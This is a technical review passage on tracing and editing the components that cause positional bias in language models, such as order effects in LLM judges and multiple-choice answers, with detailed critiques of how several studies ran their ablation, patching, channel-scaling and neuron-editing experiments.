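This omission appears to matter a lot. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) studied 41 openly available models that judged pairs of answers. They ranked each model's components by direct logit attribution, then by how much knocking out each one changed the verdict. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.31. Attribution peaked at layer 30, while the largest causal effect came at layer 18. They estimate that 82% of the biased effect travels indirectly, through later components. Direct attribution is therefore better at finding the components that produce the verdict than the ones that bias it.

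### Switching heads off

Ablation measures a head's direct and indirect effects together. The investigator switches off one head at a time and, for each one, runs both orders again and records how the positional part and the preference change.

The simplest way to switch a head off is to set its output to zero, but zero can be a very unusual value for that head. Suppose one coordinate of the output is 5.4 when company X comes first and 5.0 when company Y does. The order of the companies shifts the coordinate only 0.2 from its average of 5.2. Setting the output to zero also removes that average, which later layers learned to work with. If the answer changes, it may be because the missing average disrupted those layers.

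Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over many prompts, which keeps the activations closer to their usual range. To study option order, we can average over just the two orders of the same question. In the example, the head would output 5.2 for both orders, which removes the effect of order and keeps what the head contributes about the companies. This is simplest at the last token, because the two prompts end with the same words.

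### Patching between the two orders

Activation patching copies some activations from one run of a model into another. To apply it to option order, the investigator runs the question in both orders and saves the activations. The investigator then reruns the Y-first prompt, replacing one head's output at the last token with its saved output from the X-first run and letting the model compute everything else as usual.

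In the worked example, X's logit minus Y's is 3 with X first and −1 with Y first. If patching a head into the Y-first run raises the difference from −1 to 2, the patch has covered three quarters of the distance:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{2 - (-1)}{3 - (-1)} = 0.75$$

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes in detail how to patch attention heads. It replaces each head's output before the output matrix $W_O$, where the heads are still separate. One control patches the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the suspected group, and a second takes the activation from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different tokens.

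That second control could be useful for positional bias. The replacement activation would come from a question about two other companies. If that activation still pushed the model towards the same slot, the head would be carrying information about the slot rather than about a particular company's name.

The biases a patch can detect depend on how the model has to answer. When the answer is a company's name, patching a late head that writes directly to the logits changes the answer if the head always favours the first-listed company, because its output then differs between the two orders. A head that always favours company X has the same output in both orders, so patching it changes nothing.

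With letters, the result is reversed. A head that always favours A produces the same output in both runs, so patching can't detect it. A head that always favours X pushes towards A in one order and B in the other, so patching it changes the answer even though it has no positional bias. Names are therefore better for finding late heads that carry position. Earlier heads are harder to interpret because they may represent the model's choice as a slot, which later layers turn into a name.

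In their main patching experiment, Mukherjee and Sitaram copied the last token's whole residual-stream vector from a run with the two answers swapped, at ten depths in the network. For each judge, they looked for the earliest depth at which this changed the verdict on most of 8 to 12 pairs. The median was 58% of the way through the layers. The logit lens didn't match the final verdict until 91% of the way through. Patching changed the verdict at an earlier depth than the logit lens matched it in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements.

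A jump in the logit lens can therefore come well after the layers that determine the verdict. But the experiment locates the verdict as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of position. If the verdict is a label such as A or B, a judge that always picks the first answer gives the same label in both runs, so copying the final vector from one run to the other doesn't change it. The verdicts that a late patch can change are mostly those based on the answers' content.

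Mukherjee and Sitaram's evidence on heads bears more directly on positional bias. Switching off the heads they ranked highest for position reduced the bias gap by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Switching off heads they chose on one benchmark reduced the gap by 51% on others. This is good evidence that a small group of heads accounts for much of the bias in these judges. But the paper doesn't list the heads or give an exact formula for the bias gap, and about half of the gap remained.

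Patching every head in a large model takes many runs, so attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of each patch. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared these estimates with full patching on Llama-3.1-70B. The two methods agreed on 95% of the top 20 heads, but the rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60. Attribution patching therefore seems good enough to produce a list of candidates. It estimates the effect of restoring a head's normal output in a disrupted run. The paper uses a separate ablation experiment to measure the effect of removing a head from a normal run.

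### Positional bias in Qwen2.5

Dimino and colleagues used the logit lens and head ablation to trace the bias in models' answers to their investment questions. They combined 306 ordered pairs of companies with ten investment criteria, two prompt templates and four descriptions of the adviser, and ran each combination three times, which gave 73,440 observations per model.

The table shows how many percentage points a company's probability typically changed when it moved from second place to first, for the first template and the neutral adviser. A negative number means the model favoured the second-listed company.

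| Criterion | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals | 81.4 | 82.7 | 7.9 |
| Market sentiment | 82.7 | 35.2 | −2.1 |
| Environmental, social and governance | 76.5 | 49.3 | −2.0 |
| Technical indicators | 82.7 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Risk | 62.1 | 31.9 | 28.1 |
| Growth | 74.6 | 36.5 | 0.0 |
| Dividends | 68.1 | 59.0 | 0.0 |
| Sector leadership | 75.2 | 46.7 | 0.0 |
| Innovation | 64.9 | 23.1 | 0.0 |
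| General attractiveness | 72.5 | 50.8 | 0.0 |

The 14-billion-parameter model was much less biased than the others, with only risk and fundamentals more than about two points from zero. But many of its zeros may come from probabilities close to 0% or 100%, which position can barely change. Position could still substantially affect its logits.

The paper also reports an effect size, $r$, from a test of whether the changes consistently go in one direction. With this many pairs, $r$ can't exceed about 0.87, even if every company gains from being first. It was between 0.82 and 0.87 on every criterion for both smaller models, so it barely reflects the large drop in bias between them. For the 14-billion-parameter model on growth, $r$ was 0.53 although the typical change was 0.0 points, because tiny changes can raise it if they go in a consistent direction.

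Dimino and colleagues conclude that describing the adviser as conservative increases the 14-billion-parameter model's bias on most criteria, which is true of $r$ but not of the change in probability. The conservative description produced the 48.8-point lean towards the second-listed company on growth questions, but reduced the bias on risk from 28.1 points to 0.0 and on fundamentals from 7.9 to 0.3.

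The score used to trace the bias was the difference between the first and second companies' logits. The method is called "direct logit attribution" but is actually a logit lens, because it puts the whole residual stream through the output matrix at every token. The highest scores were in layers 12 to 24 of the two smaller models and 32 to 48 of the largest, mostly at tokens in the second half of the prompt. At the last token, the ranks of the two companies' names were similar in the early layers and diverged after about layer 20 in the smaller models and layers 35 to 40 in the largest.

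They then set each head's output to zero in turn. Some heads scored high across the criteria and both templates. In the table below, L21H9 means head 9 in layer 21. The last column gives the overlap between the high-scoring heads for the two templates.

| Model | Recurrent heads | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | L16H0, L17H3, L21H9, L21H11, L22H4 | 39.5% |
| 7B | L0H7, L17H27, L18H9, L18H25, L23H10 | 45.7% |
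| 14B | L25H7, L29H12, L30H7, L30H8, L30H20, L30H38, L32H4, L32H30, L32H33, L35H10, L35H30, L36H21, L36H23 | 41.8% |

In the largest model, nine of the 13 heads come before layers 35 to 40, where the ranks of the two names separate. As in Mukherjee and Sitaram's judges, many components that influence the choice seem to come before the layers where the choice is visible through the lens.

### Whether the scores isolate position

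Dimino and colleagues score a head by how much the logit difference drops when the head is removed. In the worked example, the head that carries position scores 1.8 in both orders. The head that carries the preference for X scores 1 with X first and −1 with Y first. Averaging over the two orders gives 1.8 for the first head and 0 for the second, which correctly identifies the positional head.

But a head that carries only a preference can still score high on individual prompts or when the calculation ignores signs. The data contained both orders of every pair, so the scores could have separated position from preference. The paper describes keeping scores above the 90th percentile and combining them across criteria and templates, but it doesn't mention averaging the two orders first. Some of the listed heads may therefore compare companies or retrieve facts about them.

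The lens results have problems too. At a token in the middle of the question, the lens estimates the next word of the question, not the model's answer. The formula in the paper also leaves out the final normalisation step, so longer residual-stream vectors get higher scores, and these vectors tend to grow with depth. That could push the highest scores towards later layers without any increase in bias.

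The rank and probability results also conflict. The ranks suggest that the 7-billion-parameter model slightly favours the second-listed company, but its probabilities favour the first by 23 to 83 points on every criterion. The paper's definition of the rank measure appears to have its sign reversed, but correcting the sign would create the same conflict for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

The paper also says that the second template produces an early signal because it puts the companies before the criterion, but in the printed prompts it is the first template that does this ("Between company1 and company2, which is the better investment...").

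Dimino and colleagues call the recurring heads "bias engines" and recommend targeting them to reduce the bias. Their evidence supports treating these heads only as candidates. The team didn't try a remedy, and they report no test in which they switched off the listed heads together or compared them with random ones.

### Changing position without changing the text

Swapping two options changes more than their positions. It also changes which option's tokens can attend to the other's. In a model that uses RoPE, researchers can leave the text alone and change only the rotation that tells a head how far apart two tokens are. To make a head treat a query at position $i$ as if it were at position $i'$, they replace the rotation in its attention score for the key at position $j$:

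$$q_i^\top R_{j-i}\,k_j \quad\longrightarrow\quad q_i^\top R_{j-i'}\,k_j$$

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Retrieval and competition*, used this test on ESM2-8M, a small model that predicts hidden amino acids in proteins. Most proteins start with the amino acid methionine. When the researchers hid the first amino acid, the model predicted methionine in 57 of 63 test sequences, including shuffled and random ones. It almost never did so when the hidden amino acid was in the interior of the sequence.

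The head that writes most of the methionine signal is in the last layer. When an amino acid was hidden inside the sequence and that head was given the rotation for the first position, the model predicted methionine in only 0.7% of cases. Also changing the rotations in twelve heads from earlier layers raised the figure to 79.3%. Five of those twelve heads were enough for 71.6%.

Position affects the last-layer head through its query's content as well as its rotation, because earlier heads have already used position to build that query. Jedryszek and Crook copied the content, the rotation, or both from a run with the first amino acid hidden. Copying the content restored the prediction in 34% of cases, copying the rotation in 1%, and copying both in 93%.

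The same approach could test option order in a language model. An investigator would rotate each option's keys as if the option were in the other slot, then recalculate the positional part and the preference. If the positional part fell and the preference didn't, that would be good evidence that the head uses rotary position to produce the bias. Rotating every query and key by the same extra amount should change nothing, so this is a simple way to check the code. In the protein model, it changed the result by less than 0.00002.

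If the swap has no effect, the head may still be biased, because positional information could reach it through the residual stream. Language models also have a causal mask, which the protein model lacks. The second option's tokens will already have attended to the first option, and changing the rotation doesn't undo this.

When Jedryszek and Crook removed the rotation at the hidden amino acid in any single layer, the model still predicted methionine at the first position, though less strongly. Replacing it with the wrong rotation did more harm because this misaligned the query with the key it needed to match.

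### How a trace can mislead

Switching off one head at a time can miss a bias that several heads carry. If two heads each provide enough positional information to produce the full bias, removing either one might lower the positional part only from 2 to 1.9, so each would look unimportant when tested alone. Removing both might lower it to 0.3.

Backup heads, which contribute little in normal use but take over when another head stops working, cause a similar problem. The protein model has a simpler kind of redundancy, in which several heads carry similar signals all along. In both cases, investigators need to switch off groups of heads as well as individual ones.

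The result of an ablation can also depend on which tokens it is applied to. When Jedryszek and Crook switched off components only at the hidden amino acid, removing last-layer attention was the only change that usually broke the prediction. When they switched components off at every token, early-layer MLPs became essential too, because they prepare the information that the last-layer head reads from the start-of-sequence marker.

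A percentile threshold will always produce a list of important heads, even in a model with no positional bias. The top 10% also contains more heads in a larger model because the model has more heads in total. This may be why Dimino and colleagues found the bias spread more widely in the 14-billion-parameter model. A better cutoff would be a minimum effect on the positional part, based on the effects of randomly chosen heads.

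The figures for the overlap between templates are somewhat more reassuring. Two random selections of 10% of the heads would share about 10% of their members, so an overlap of around 40% is unlikely to be chance. But the shared heads may just be the ones that attend to company names, and more than half of the selected heads didn't overlap. A more informative test would be to choose heads using one template and measure how much of the bias they account for in the other.

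In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) ran this kind of test on a different bias, in which a misleading cue such as "I think the answer is B" made a model abandon a correct answer to a multiple-choice question. They replaced each head's output with its output from the prompt without the cue, and ranked the heads by how many of the correct answers this restored. They then patched the top eight heads together, mostly on cases they hadn't used for the ranking.

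Patching these heads undid between 69% and 92% of the changes in three models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B), while patching random sets of the same size undid at most 8%. In two models, Gupta and colleagues also selected heads without using one of the four types of cue, and patching those heads still undid 60% to 98% of the changes that cue caused. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more heads. A study of option order could use the same design, though these results don't show that the same heads respond to option order.

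Random controls can mislead as well. In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues compared two training stages of the same model, one of which was more sensitive to cues. They swapped attention patterns between the two stages in six middle layers, which moved each version 61% to 73% of the way to the other's sensitivity. In Tulu-3-8B, however, swapping some random sets of six layers had just as large an effect. Those sets all included layer 17, which contains the main head that passes on the effect of the cue. The researchers then drew 20 new random sets that excluded this layer and the others they already suspected. Swapping these never moved the model's sensitivity by as much as 30% of the difference between the two stages.

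## Editing the hidden channels, neurons and heads that carry the bias

Tracing produces a list of candidate components, and the next step is to change one and see whether the bias falls. Researchers have tried this on single coordinates of the residual stream, neurons inside MLPs and attention heads. Most of these experiments date from 2024 and used models that are now well out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The procedures still apply to newer models and can fail in the same ways.

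*Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the smallest edit. A channel is one coordinate of the residual stream, the same coordinate for every token. The method scales one channel out of several thousand, and only where the last token's attention weights are computed.

### How early layers affect later attention

Much of their evidence comes from key-value retrieval, in which the model has to return the value paired with a given random string, as in Lu and colleagues' probe experiments. With 50 pairs, Mistral-7B did worst when the correct pair was in the middle. In layers 15 to 20 of the model's 32, the last token attended mainly to the correct pair, but less strongly when that pair was in the middle. Shallower layers attended to the start or end of the prompt regardless of where the correct pair was.

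Yu and colleagues then changed the causal mask in the early layers, up to layer 8, so that the tokens of the correct pair could attend only to each other and to the first token of the prompt. The first pair in a list can attend to about the same amount, so the change should make the correct pair resemble a first pair. They did not change the mask in layers 15 to 20, so any effect there had to come through the vectors that the early layers produced. Wherever the correct pair stood in the list, attention to it rose in those later layers and accuracy rose too, and the middle positions almost matched the start.

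Changing the position encoding had less effect. Giving the correct pair the last pair's position numbers helped somewhat, but giving it the first pair's numbers hurt when the correct pair was actually near the end. Yu and colleagues made these changes in every layer. When they changed the position numbers only in early layers, attention in later layers stayed almost the same.

This is good evidence that the early mask affects later attention, but weaker evidence that the effect is due to position. A pair that can't attend to the other pairs also takes in nothing from dozens of other random strings, so its vectors may simply be easier to match. One way to tell these explanations apart would be to replace the earlier pairs with the same number of tokens of neutral text and let the pair attend to them, which would keep its position but remove the interference.

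### Finding a channel that follows position

If the residual stream contains position information, some channels might rise or fall steadily from the start of a prompt to the end. The search for them goes as follows:

1. Run the model on 2,000 random strings of 1,000 tokens each and average the results. This gives a curve for every channel in every layer, showing how the channel's value changes with position.
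2. Drop the first 30 tokens, whose values are often hundreds of times larger than normal, and fit a cubic curve to the rest.
3. Keep the channels whose fitted curve only rises or only falls in more than a quarter of the layers.
4. Score each one for smoothness and keep the best ten.
5. Scale each of the ten in turn and choose the one that gives the lowest loss (the smallest prediction error) on 100 key-value retrieval prompts, with the correct pair in different places.

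The smoothness score is

$$\int |h''(p)|^2\, dp$$

where $h(p)$ is the channel's value at position $p$, and lower scores are better. The score isn't adjusted for the size of the channel's values. Dividing a channel by ten would divide its score by a hundred, so the ranking favours channels that barely change at all. The whole search takes about ten minutes, compared with nearly three days to try every channel of a 7-billion-parameter model.

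The position information in these channels seems to come mainly from the causal mask. Yu and colleagues found such a channel even in a version of TinyLlama that has no position encoding. In Mistral-7B, they looked at channel 213 for tokens 400 to 600 of a random text. When they blocked those tokens from attending to the first 400, the channel's values dropped sharply. Subtracting 200 from the tokens' position numbers made little difference.

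To test whether the channel affects attention, they subtracted 0.3 from channel 213 for the tokens of a single pair in layers 15 to 20. Since cutting tokens off from earlier text also lowers this channel, the subtraction should make the pair look earlier than it is. Attention to the pair rose above the level of the first pair in the list. The same thing happened when they edited the 36th pair, although the 26th was the correct one. The channel can therefore shift attention, even to irrelevant pairs. They ran no matching test on other channels, so it isn't clear how special channel 213 is.

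The fifth step of the search mattered most. On a set with 20 documents per question, LLaMA-2-7B answered 31.3% of questions correctly with no edit, 30.1% when Yu and colleagues edited the channel found without that step, and 40.6% when they edited the channel from the full search. For Gemma-7B, the three figures were 28.0%, 26.5% and 34.6%. So a channel can track position closely and still be the wrong one to edit. A model can contain information without using it, which also makes probe results hard to interpret.

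### What the scaling does

Let $f_\gamma(x)$ be the vector $x$ with the chosen channel multiplied by a factor $\gamma$. In a model with RoPE, the attention score between the last token $l$ and an earlier token $j$ becomes

$$\frac{\bigl(R_l W_Q f_\gamma(x_l)\bigr)^\top \bigl(R_j W_K f_\gamma(x_j)\bigr)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce queries and keys. The value vectors stay as they were, and so does the attention of every token before the last. The edit therefore changes how much the last token takes from each place, but not what is available there.

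In a simplified case, the query is fixed and the unedited channel adds 1 to the score of an early document and nothing to the score of a late one. If the documents match the question equally well, scaling the channel by $\gamma$ gives the early one $e^\gamma$ times the attention of the late one. That is 2.7 times as much with no edit ($\gamma = 1$), 1.6 times as much when $\gamma$ is 0.5, and an equal amount when $\gamma$ is 0. When $\gamma$ is −1, the early document gets 0.37 times as much, so the bias is reversed.

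Yu and colleagues saw this pattern in Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on LLaMA-2. Factors above 1 moved attention towards the start of the prompt, and strongly negative ones moved it towards the end. Attention was fairly even for factors between 0.5 and −1, and average accuracy also peaked in that range.

They chose the factor by trying 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1 and keeping the one with the lowest loss. Five of their eight models ended up with 0, which removes the channel from the calculation. The two LLaMA-2 models used −1. Qwen1.5-7B used 0.2, which isn't one of the four listed values.

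The layers were chosen by trial and error. Scaling in the first or last layers made the output unstable, so the standard edit covers layers 10 to 25 in most of the 32-layer models. Applying the edit to every token's attention raised LLaMA-2-7B's score further, to 44.0%, but four other models did worse than with the standard version.

### Results by model

The table gives accuracy before and after the edit. The NaturalQuestions test uses 20 documents per question, the retrieval test uses 140 pairs, and LongBench consists of 16 long-context tasks. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst of the five positions in Yu and colleagues' results.

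| Model | NaturalQuestions, accuracy | NaturalQuestions, gap | Retrieval, accuracy | Retrieval, gap | LongBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 31.3 → 40.6 | 14.4 → 18.2 | 55.6 → 63.8 | 53.4 → 56.6 | 33.3 → 33.6 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 44.1 → 49.3 | 11.4 → 14.8 | 71.0 → 53.9 | 47.8 → 67.8 | 29.1 → 30.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | 53.1 → 56.4 | 24.6 → 12.6 | 20.0 → 31.1 | 98.2 → 90.2 | 30.0 → 30.3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 50.2 → 52.7 | 23.0 → 19.8 | 62.2 → 73.1 | 77.4 → 61.8 | 35.7 → 36.9 |
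| Mistral-7B | 59.5 → 60.9 | 7.6 → 7.6 | 94.2 → 94.2 | 10.8 → 7.0 | 43.8 → 44.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 28.0 → 34.6 | 4.4 → 4.6 | 82.3 → 97.5 | 37.6 → 3.8 | 25.5 → 25.7 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 56.8 → 58.3 | 21.2 → 13.8 | 79.6 → 92.5 | 43.6 → 22.2 | 42.2 → 42.2 |
| MPT-30B | 47.4 → 50.0 | 42.2 → 34.4 | 50.7 → 65.9 | 42.4 → 52.4 | 29.9 → 29.9 |

Accuracy on NaturalQuestions rose for all eight models, by up to 9.3 points. Accuracy on retrieval rose for six of them, by up to 15.2 points. The NaturalQuestions result is more convincing because the search had used retrieval prompts to choose the channel and the factor.

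However, a model can become more accurate without becoming less biased. On NaturalQuestions, the accuracy gap between positions narrowed for only four models. LLaMA-2-7B originally scored 32.4% when the answer was in the first document, 23.8% when it was in the fifth and 38.2% when it was in the last. After the edit, its accuracy rose steadily from 33.6% at the first position to 51.8% at the last. The model became more accurate overall, but its U-shaped curve turned into a recency bias. Only the two Vicuna models and Qwen narrowed their gaps on both tests. Gemma had the best single result, with almost no gap left on retrieval.

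LLaMA-2-13B's retrieval accuracy fell from 71.0% to 53.9%. The model already did best with the pair at the end, and a factor of −1 pushes attention further toward the end. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 41.2% when the pair came first, but only from 86.8% to 84.8% when it came last. The overall drop is odd because the search was supposed to choose the factor with the lowest loss on this same task.

A mistake in the channel number might be involved. Yu and colleagues list channel 2,393 for both LLaMA-2-7B and the Vicuna model of that size, but for the 13-billion-parameter models they list 4,283 for LLaMA-2 and 4,923 for Vicuna. Vicuna is built on LLaMA-2, so one would expect the larger pair to share a channel too. One of the numbers may be a misprint, or the team may have edited the wrong channel in LLaMA-2-13B.

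Average LongBench scores barely changed, which Yu and colleagues attribute to positional bias having little influence on these tasks. Some individual scores changed more, with LLaMA-2-13B gaining 9.2 points on questions about a single document and losing 5.0 on questions about several.

### What else the channel might do

A channel that follows position could also help the model keep track of order, so Yu and colleagues tested three of the edited models on MMLU and on putting events from a long text into chronological order. MMLU scores rose by 0.07 to 0.59 points. On the ordering task, two models' scores did not change, and Mistral-7B's rose from 18.75% to 19.79%.

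The ordering test can't rule out damage because it is too small and too hard. Its scores are all multiples of 1/96, so Mistral's improvement probably comes from a single question. The models also get only 19% to 28% of the questions right, so their scores have little room to fall. None of the three was tested with a factor of −1, the most drastic setting and the one that caused the large drop in retrieval.

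Yu and colleagues report that the edit increased LLaMA-2-7B's running time from 22 to 32 minutes for 500 retrieval prompts, and from 14 to 15 minutes for 500 document questions.

This method probably won't do much to reduce bias from the order of answer options. Averaged over layers, the value of channel 213 in Mistral changes by about 1 across 1,000 tokens, so it would be nearly the same for two short, adjacent options. The method may also have little left to improve in long contexts, since Yu and colleagues say Qwen2.5 was already nearly perfect on retrieval tasks when they published.

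### GPT-2's preference for the letter A

For answer options, the first edits were to neurons. An MLP computes a number for each of its neurons and uses these numbers to weight a fixed set of vectors:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_n k_n(x)\, v_n$$

The coefficient $k_n(x)$ depends on the input, while the value vector $v_n$ is a row of the MLP's output matrix and stays the same for every prompt. If $v_n$ points towards the letter A, the neuron raises A's score whenever its coefficient is positive.

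Li and Gao (2024) looked for neurons that carry positional bias in *Anchored Answers*, using four sizes of GPT-2, a family of models from 2019. They used five multiple-choice tests and kept only questions whose correct answer wasn't A. GPT-2 Large still chose A between 97.6% and 100% of the time, and GPT-2 Small chose it between 32% and 63% of the time.

They applied the logit lens to each MLP's output at the last token and measured how much higher A's logit was than the correct letter's. The gap was largest in late layers, such as layer 34 of 36 in GPT-2 Large. Within those layers, they took the ten neurons with the largest outputs and kept any that favored A by more than 4 logits.

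Some of these neurons seem to promote the word "a" as much as the letter A. The value vector identified in GPT-2 Medium most strongly promotes "a", "an", "another" and "something". This suggests a label prior, since the neuron would promote A wherever that label appeared in the list. It also means that the neuron plays a role in predicting ordinary English text.

Li and Gao changed each value vector as follows:

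$$v_n \;\rightarrow\; v_n - w_A + 8\, w_{\text{correct}}$$

where $w_A$ and $w_{\text{correct}}$ are the rows of the output matrix for A and for the correct letter. After an edit to one neuron, GPT-2 Small answered 100% of the questions correctly on all five tests.

This result is implausibly good. One of the tests uses the ARC science questions, on which the much larger Llama-2-7B scored about 52% in another 2024 study. Li and Gao's alternative, putting two worked examples in the prompt, gave the four GPT-2 models average accuracies of 33% to 47%. The formula explains the difference, because it appears to add the direction of the correct letter, in which case the edit itself supplies the answer. If the two rows have the same length, that term accounts for eight ninths of the shift from A towards the correct letter.

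A fair edit would be the same for every question and wouldn't use the answer key. For example, one could remove only the part of $v_n$ that separates A from the other letters:

$$v_n \;\rightarrow\; v_n - \frac{v_n^\top u}{\|u\|^2}\, u, \qquad u = w_A - \bar{w}$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the average of the output rows for the other letters. The neuron would then contribute as much to A as to the other letters on average, and any improvement in accuracy would have to come from the model's knowledge.

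The edit to attention heads also requires knowing the correct letter. Li and Gao found heads that attended more to A than to the correct letter, and swapped what each head took from the two positions. Even with the correct letter known, this rarely worked. Editing one head in GPT-2 Medium corrected over 90% of the answers on a two-option test but under 2% on a five-option test, and editing two heads in GPT-2 XL corrected almost no answers on most tests. In these models, the MLPs appear to contribute more to the bias than the heads do.

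To check for damage, Li and Gao tested the edited models on the original versions of two tasks, which have no answer options. The models completed a sentence with the right person's name 79% to 91% of the time, and chose a later year than the one in the prompt 96% to 99% of the time. Li and Gao acknowledge that the edit does some harm but don't consider it serious. Since one of the neurons promotes words like "a" and "another", testing how well the models predict ordinary text would be more relevant.

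### Masking neurons and heads in Llama-2

In *UniBias*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied classification, mainly with Llama-2. The prompt shows a few labelled examples and the model has to label a new one. Their method switches off neurons and heads that favour one label whatever the input, and it doesn't need the correct answer for each test question.

To find them, the method reads each component's output through the logit lens and applies three criteria. The component must contribute strongly to the label logits, favour some labels over others, and contribute almost the same amount on every input. For a neuron, the last criterion uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of $k_n$ divided by its mean. If $k_n$ is 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 on three inputs, the coefficient of variation is 0.04, so the neuron's contribution hardly depends on the input. Values of 0, 1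 and 5 have the same mean but give a coefficient of variation of 1.08.

The formula for the second criterion can't be right as printed, because it sums each label logit's deviation from the average, and those deviations always add up to zero. The code presumably uses their absolute values or squares.

A grid search on 20 examples per class picks the combination of thresholds that makes the average label logits most even. This makes sense when the classes are equally common. If one class is more common, the search could remove a justified preference for it.

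The clearest positional component was head 29 in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B. The prompt contained one positive and one negative film review as examples, and a new review to classify. Head 29 attended mostly to whichever example came last, even after Zhou and colleagues reversed their order. Head 19 in the same layer attended about equally to both positions on average, but more to the example whose sentiment matched the new review. Choosing the label of the example that head 19 attended to more would have classified 35 of 40 reviews correctly. Since heads in the same layer can behave so differently, there is reason to edit individual heads rather than whole layers.

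On multiple-choice questions, the combined output of certain neurons favoured the letter A, while one attention head favoured the first option even when the order of the options changed. Since A is usually first, the two preferences normally add together.

| Llama-2-7B | Unedited | Neurons only | Heads only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 87.2 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 94.5 |
| ARC | 51.9 | 51.9 | 53.0 | 53.1 |
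| MMLU | 41.7 | 42.6 | 44.7 | 44.8 |

The edit raised average accuracy over 12 datasets from 67.1% to 70.5% for Llama-2-7B and from 72.5% to 75.5% for Llama-2-13B. Unlike in GPT-2, most of the improvement on multiple-choice tests came from editing the heads. That improvement was smaller in the 13B model, where MMLU accuracy rose from 53.53% to 53.55%.

In the tests most relevant to order, Zhou and colleagues varied the choice of examples, their order or the format of the prompt. Llama-2-7B's accuracy originally varied by 8 to 26 points, depending on what they changed, but by less than 4 with the biased components masked. They don't report how often reordering the options changed the model's answer, so the effect on flip rate is unknown.

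Accuracy fell in only one of 24 comparisons, by half a point, on news topics with the larger model. But all the tasks involved labelling, and the components were chosen to suit each one. A head that attends to the latest example could be useful in other settings, such as a conversation in which the latest instruction matters most. In a preliminary test, they removed the same set of heads, those most often biased, for six tasks. Average accuracy was 74.0%, compared with 70.8% for the unedited model and 74.8% with a separate edit for each task.

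### Constant preferences and fixed edits

Removing a component that always makes the same contribution may do little to stop answers flipping. Suppose a neuron in the last layer adds 0.5 more to A's logit than to B's on every prompt. Removing it always divides the ratio of A's probability to B's by about 1.6. Dividing the model's output by a fixed label prior does the same thing, and it hardly changed the flip rate in Ok and colleagues' tests.

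Zhou and colleagues' third criterion selects components whose contribution is nearly constant, so their method may have a similar limit. It isn't exactly equivalent, because a head in layer 16 also affects everything after it. Their method also did better on average than three methods that only adjust the output probabilities, although the best of these came within 1.8 points for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger one.

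The same issue applies to activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream as the model runs. Near the output, a fixed vector acts much like a fixed adjustment to the logits. In earlier layers, it can change what later heads attend to, so its effect can vary between prompts. Subtracting 0.3 from Mistral's channel 213 was a simple form of activation steering.

A steering vector is usually the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts. To build one for positional bias, an investigator could use questions on which the model picks the same content in both orders, and so picks the first slot in one order and the second slot in the other. This would be better than simply subtracting one order from the other, because if the model always leans towards the first slot, the lean is present in both orders and the subtraction removes it. Subtracting the average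 activations of the second-slot runs from those of the first-slot runs gives a direction for choosing the first slot. The investigator could then subtract a small multiple of this direction from the model's activations and adjust the size until the average lean towards either slot was zero.

### Scaling attention to one of two candidates

*Attention Speaks Volumes* (Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran, 2024) introduced ATLAS, a method that edits attention separately for each prompt. The paper measures social stereotypes rather than positional bias, but its prompts also require a choice between two options. In one, a grandson and a grandfather are outside a shop, and the question is "Who was not comfortable using the phone?" The text doesn't give the answer, so an unbiased model should assign the two people equal probability.

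ATLAS first finds which of the two people the model assigns a higher probability. It then ranks the layers by how much attention the last token gives to that person, averaged over the heads. This reduced the bias more than ranking by the difference in attention between the two people, which had seemed more natural to Adiga and colleagues.

In the top layer, ATLAS multiplies the attention to the likelier person by a factor between 0.01 and 1. It lowers the factor step by step and stops when the ratio of the two probabilities starts to move away from 1. It then repeats the search in the next two layers, which takes up to 33 runs of the model per prompt.

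To check the ranking, they applied the same edit to different layers of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Editing the three highest-ranked layers, or just the highest-ranked one, reduced the bias more than editing three random layers, three from the middle of the ranking or the three lowest-ranked. They report that this held for every category of stereotype they tested.

The comparison shows where this edit is effective, which may not be where the bias comes from. Multiplying attention by 0.1 removes 18 percentage points in a layer that gives the more likely person 20% of its attention, but only 0.9 points in a layer that gives that person 1%. Editing the top layers would therefore have the largest effect even if the bias arose elsewhere.

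Adiga and colleagues score the results from 0 to 1, where 1 means both people are equally likely. GPT-J's score on stereotypes about age rose from 0.31 to 0.75, and the other models and categories also improved. Some improvement was almost certain, because the search adjusts each prompt to bring the two probabilities together. The edit reduced fluency only slightly. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 0.82% on average. But the edit also changed which person GPT-J chose in 26% to 83% of prompts, depending on the category.

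They don't report swapping the order of the two people, so some of what they measured could be positional bias. A model that prefers whoever comes first would also give the two people unequal probabilities.

Using ATLAS unchanged against order effects would remove the model's preferences along with the bias. In the earlier example, where the first company leads by 3 logits in one order and 1 in the other, ATLAS would push both leads toward 0, including the part that comes from the preference for X.

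A version of the edit for order bias would reduce attention to whichever company came first, using the same setting in both orders. The search would look for a setting that brings the average lean to 0 over many pairs, without requiring equal probabilities on each prompt. If the first company led by 3 logits when X came first and by 1 when Y came first, an edit that reduced each lead by 2 would leave leads of 1 and −1, and the model would choose X in both orders.

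## Changing the attention mask and position encodings

Editing a channel or a head leaves the causal mask and the position encoding unchanged, so a segment's position can still affect how the model processes it. Only these two operations depend on token order, so suitably changing both can make the answer independent of the order of segments. Milder changes, which adjust attention weights or rescale positions, only reduce the bias.

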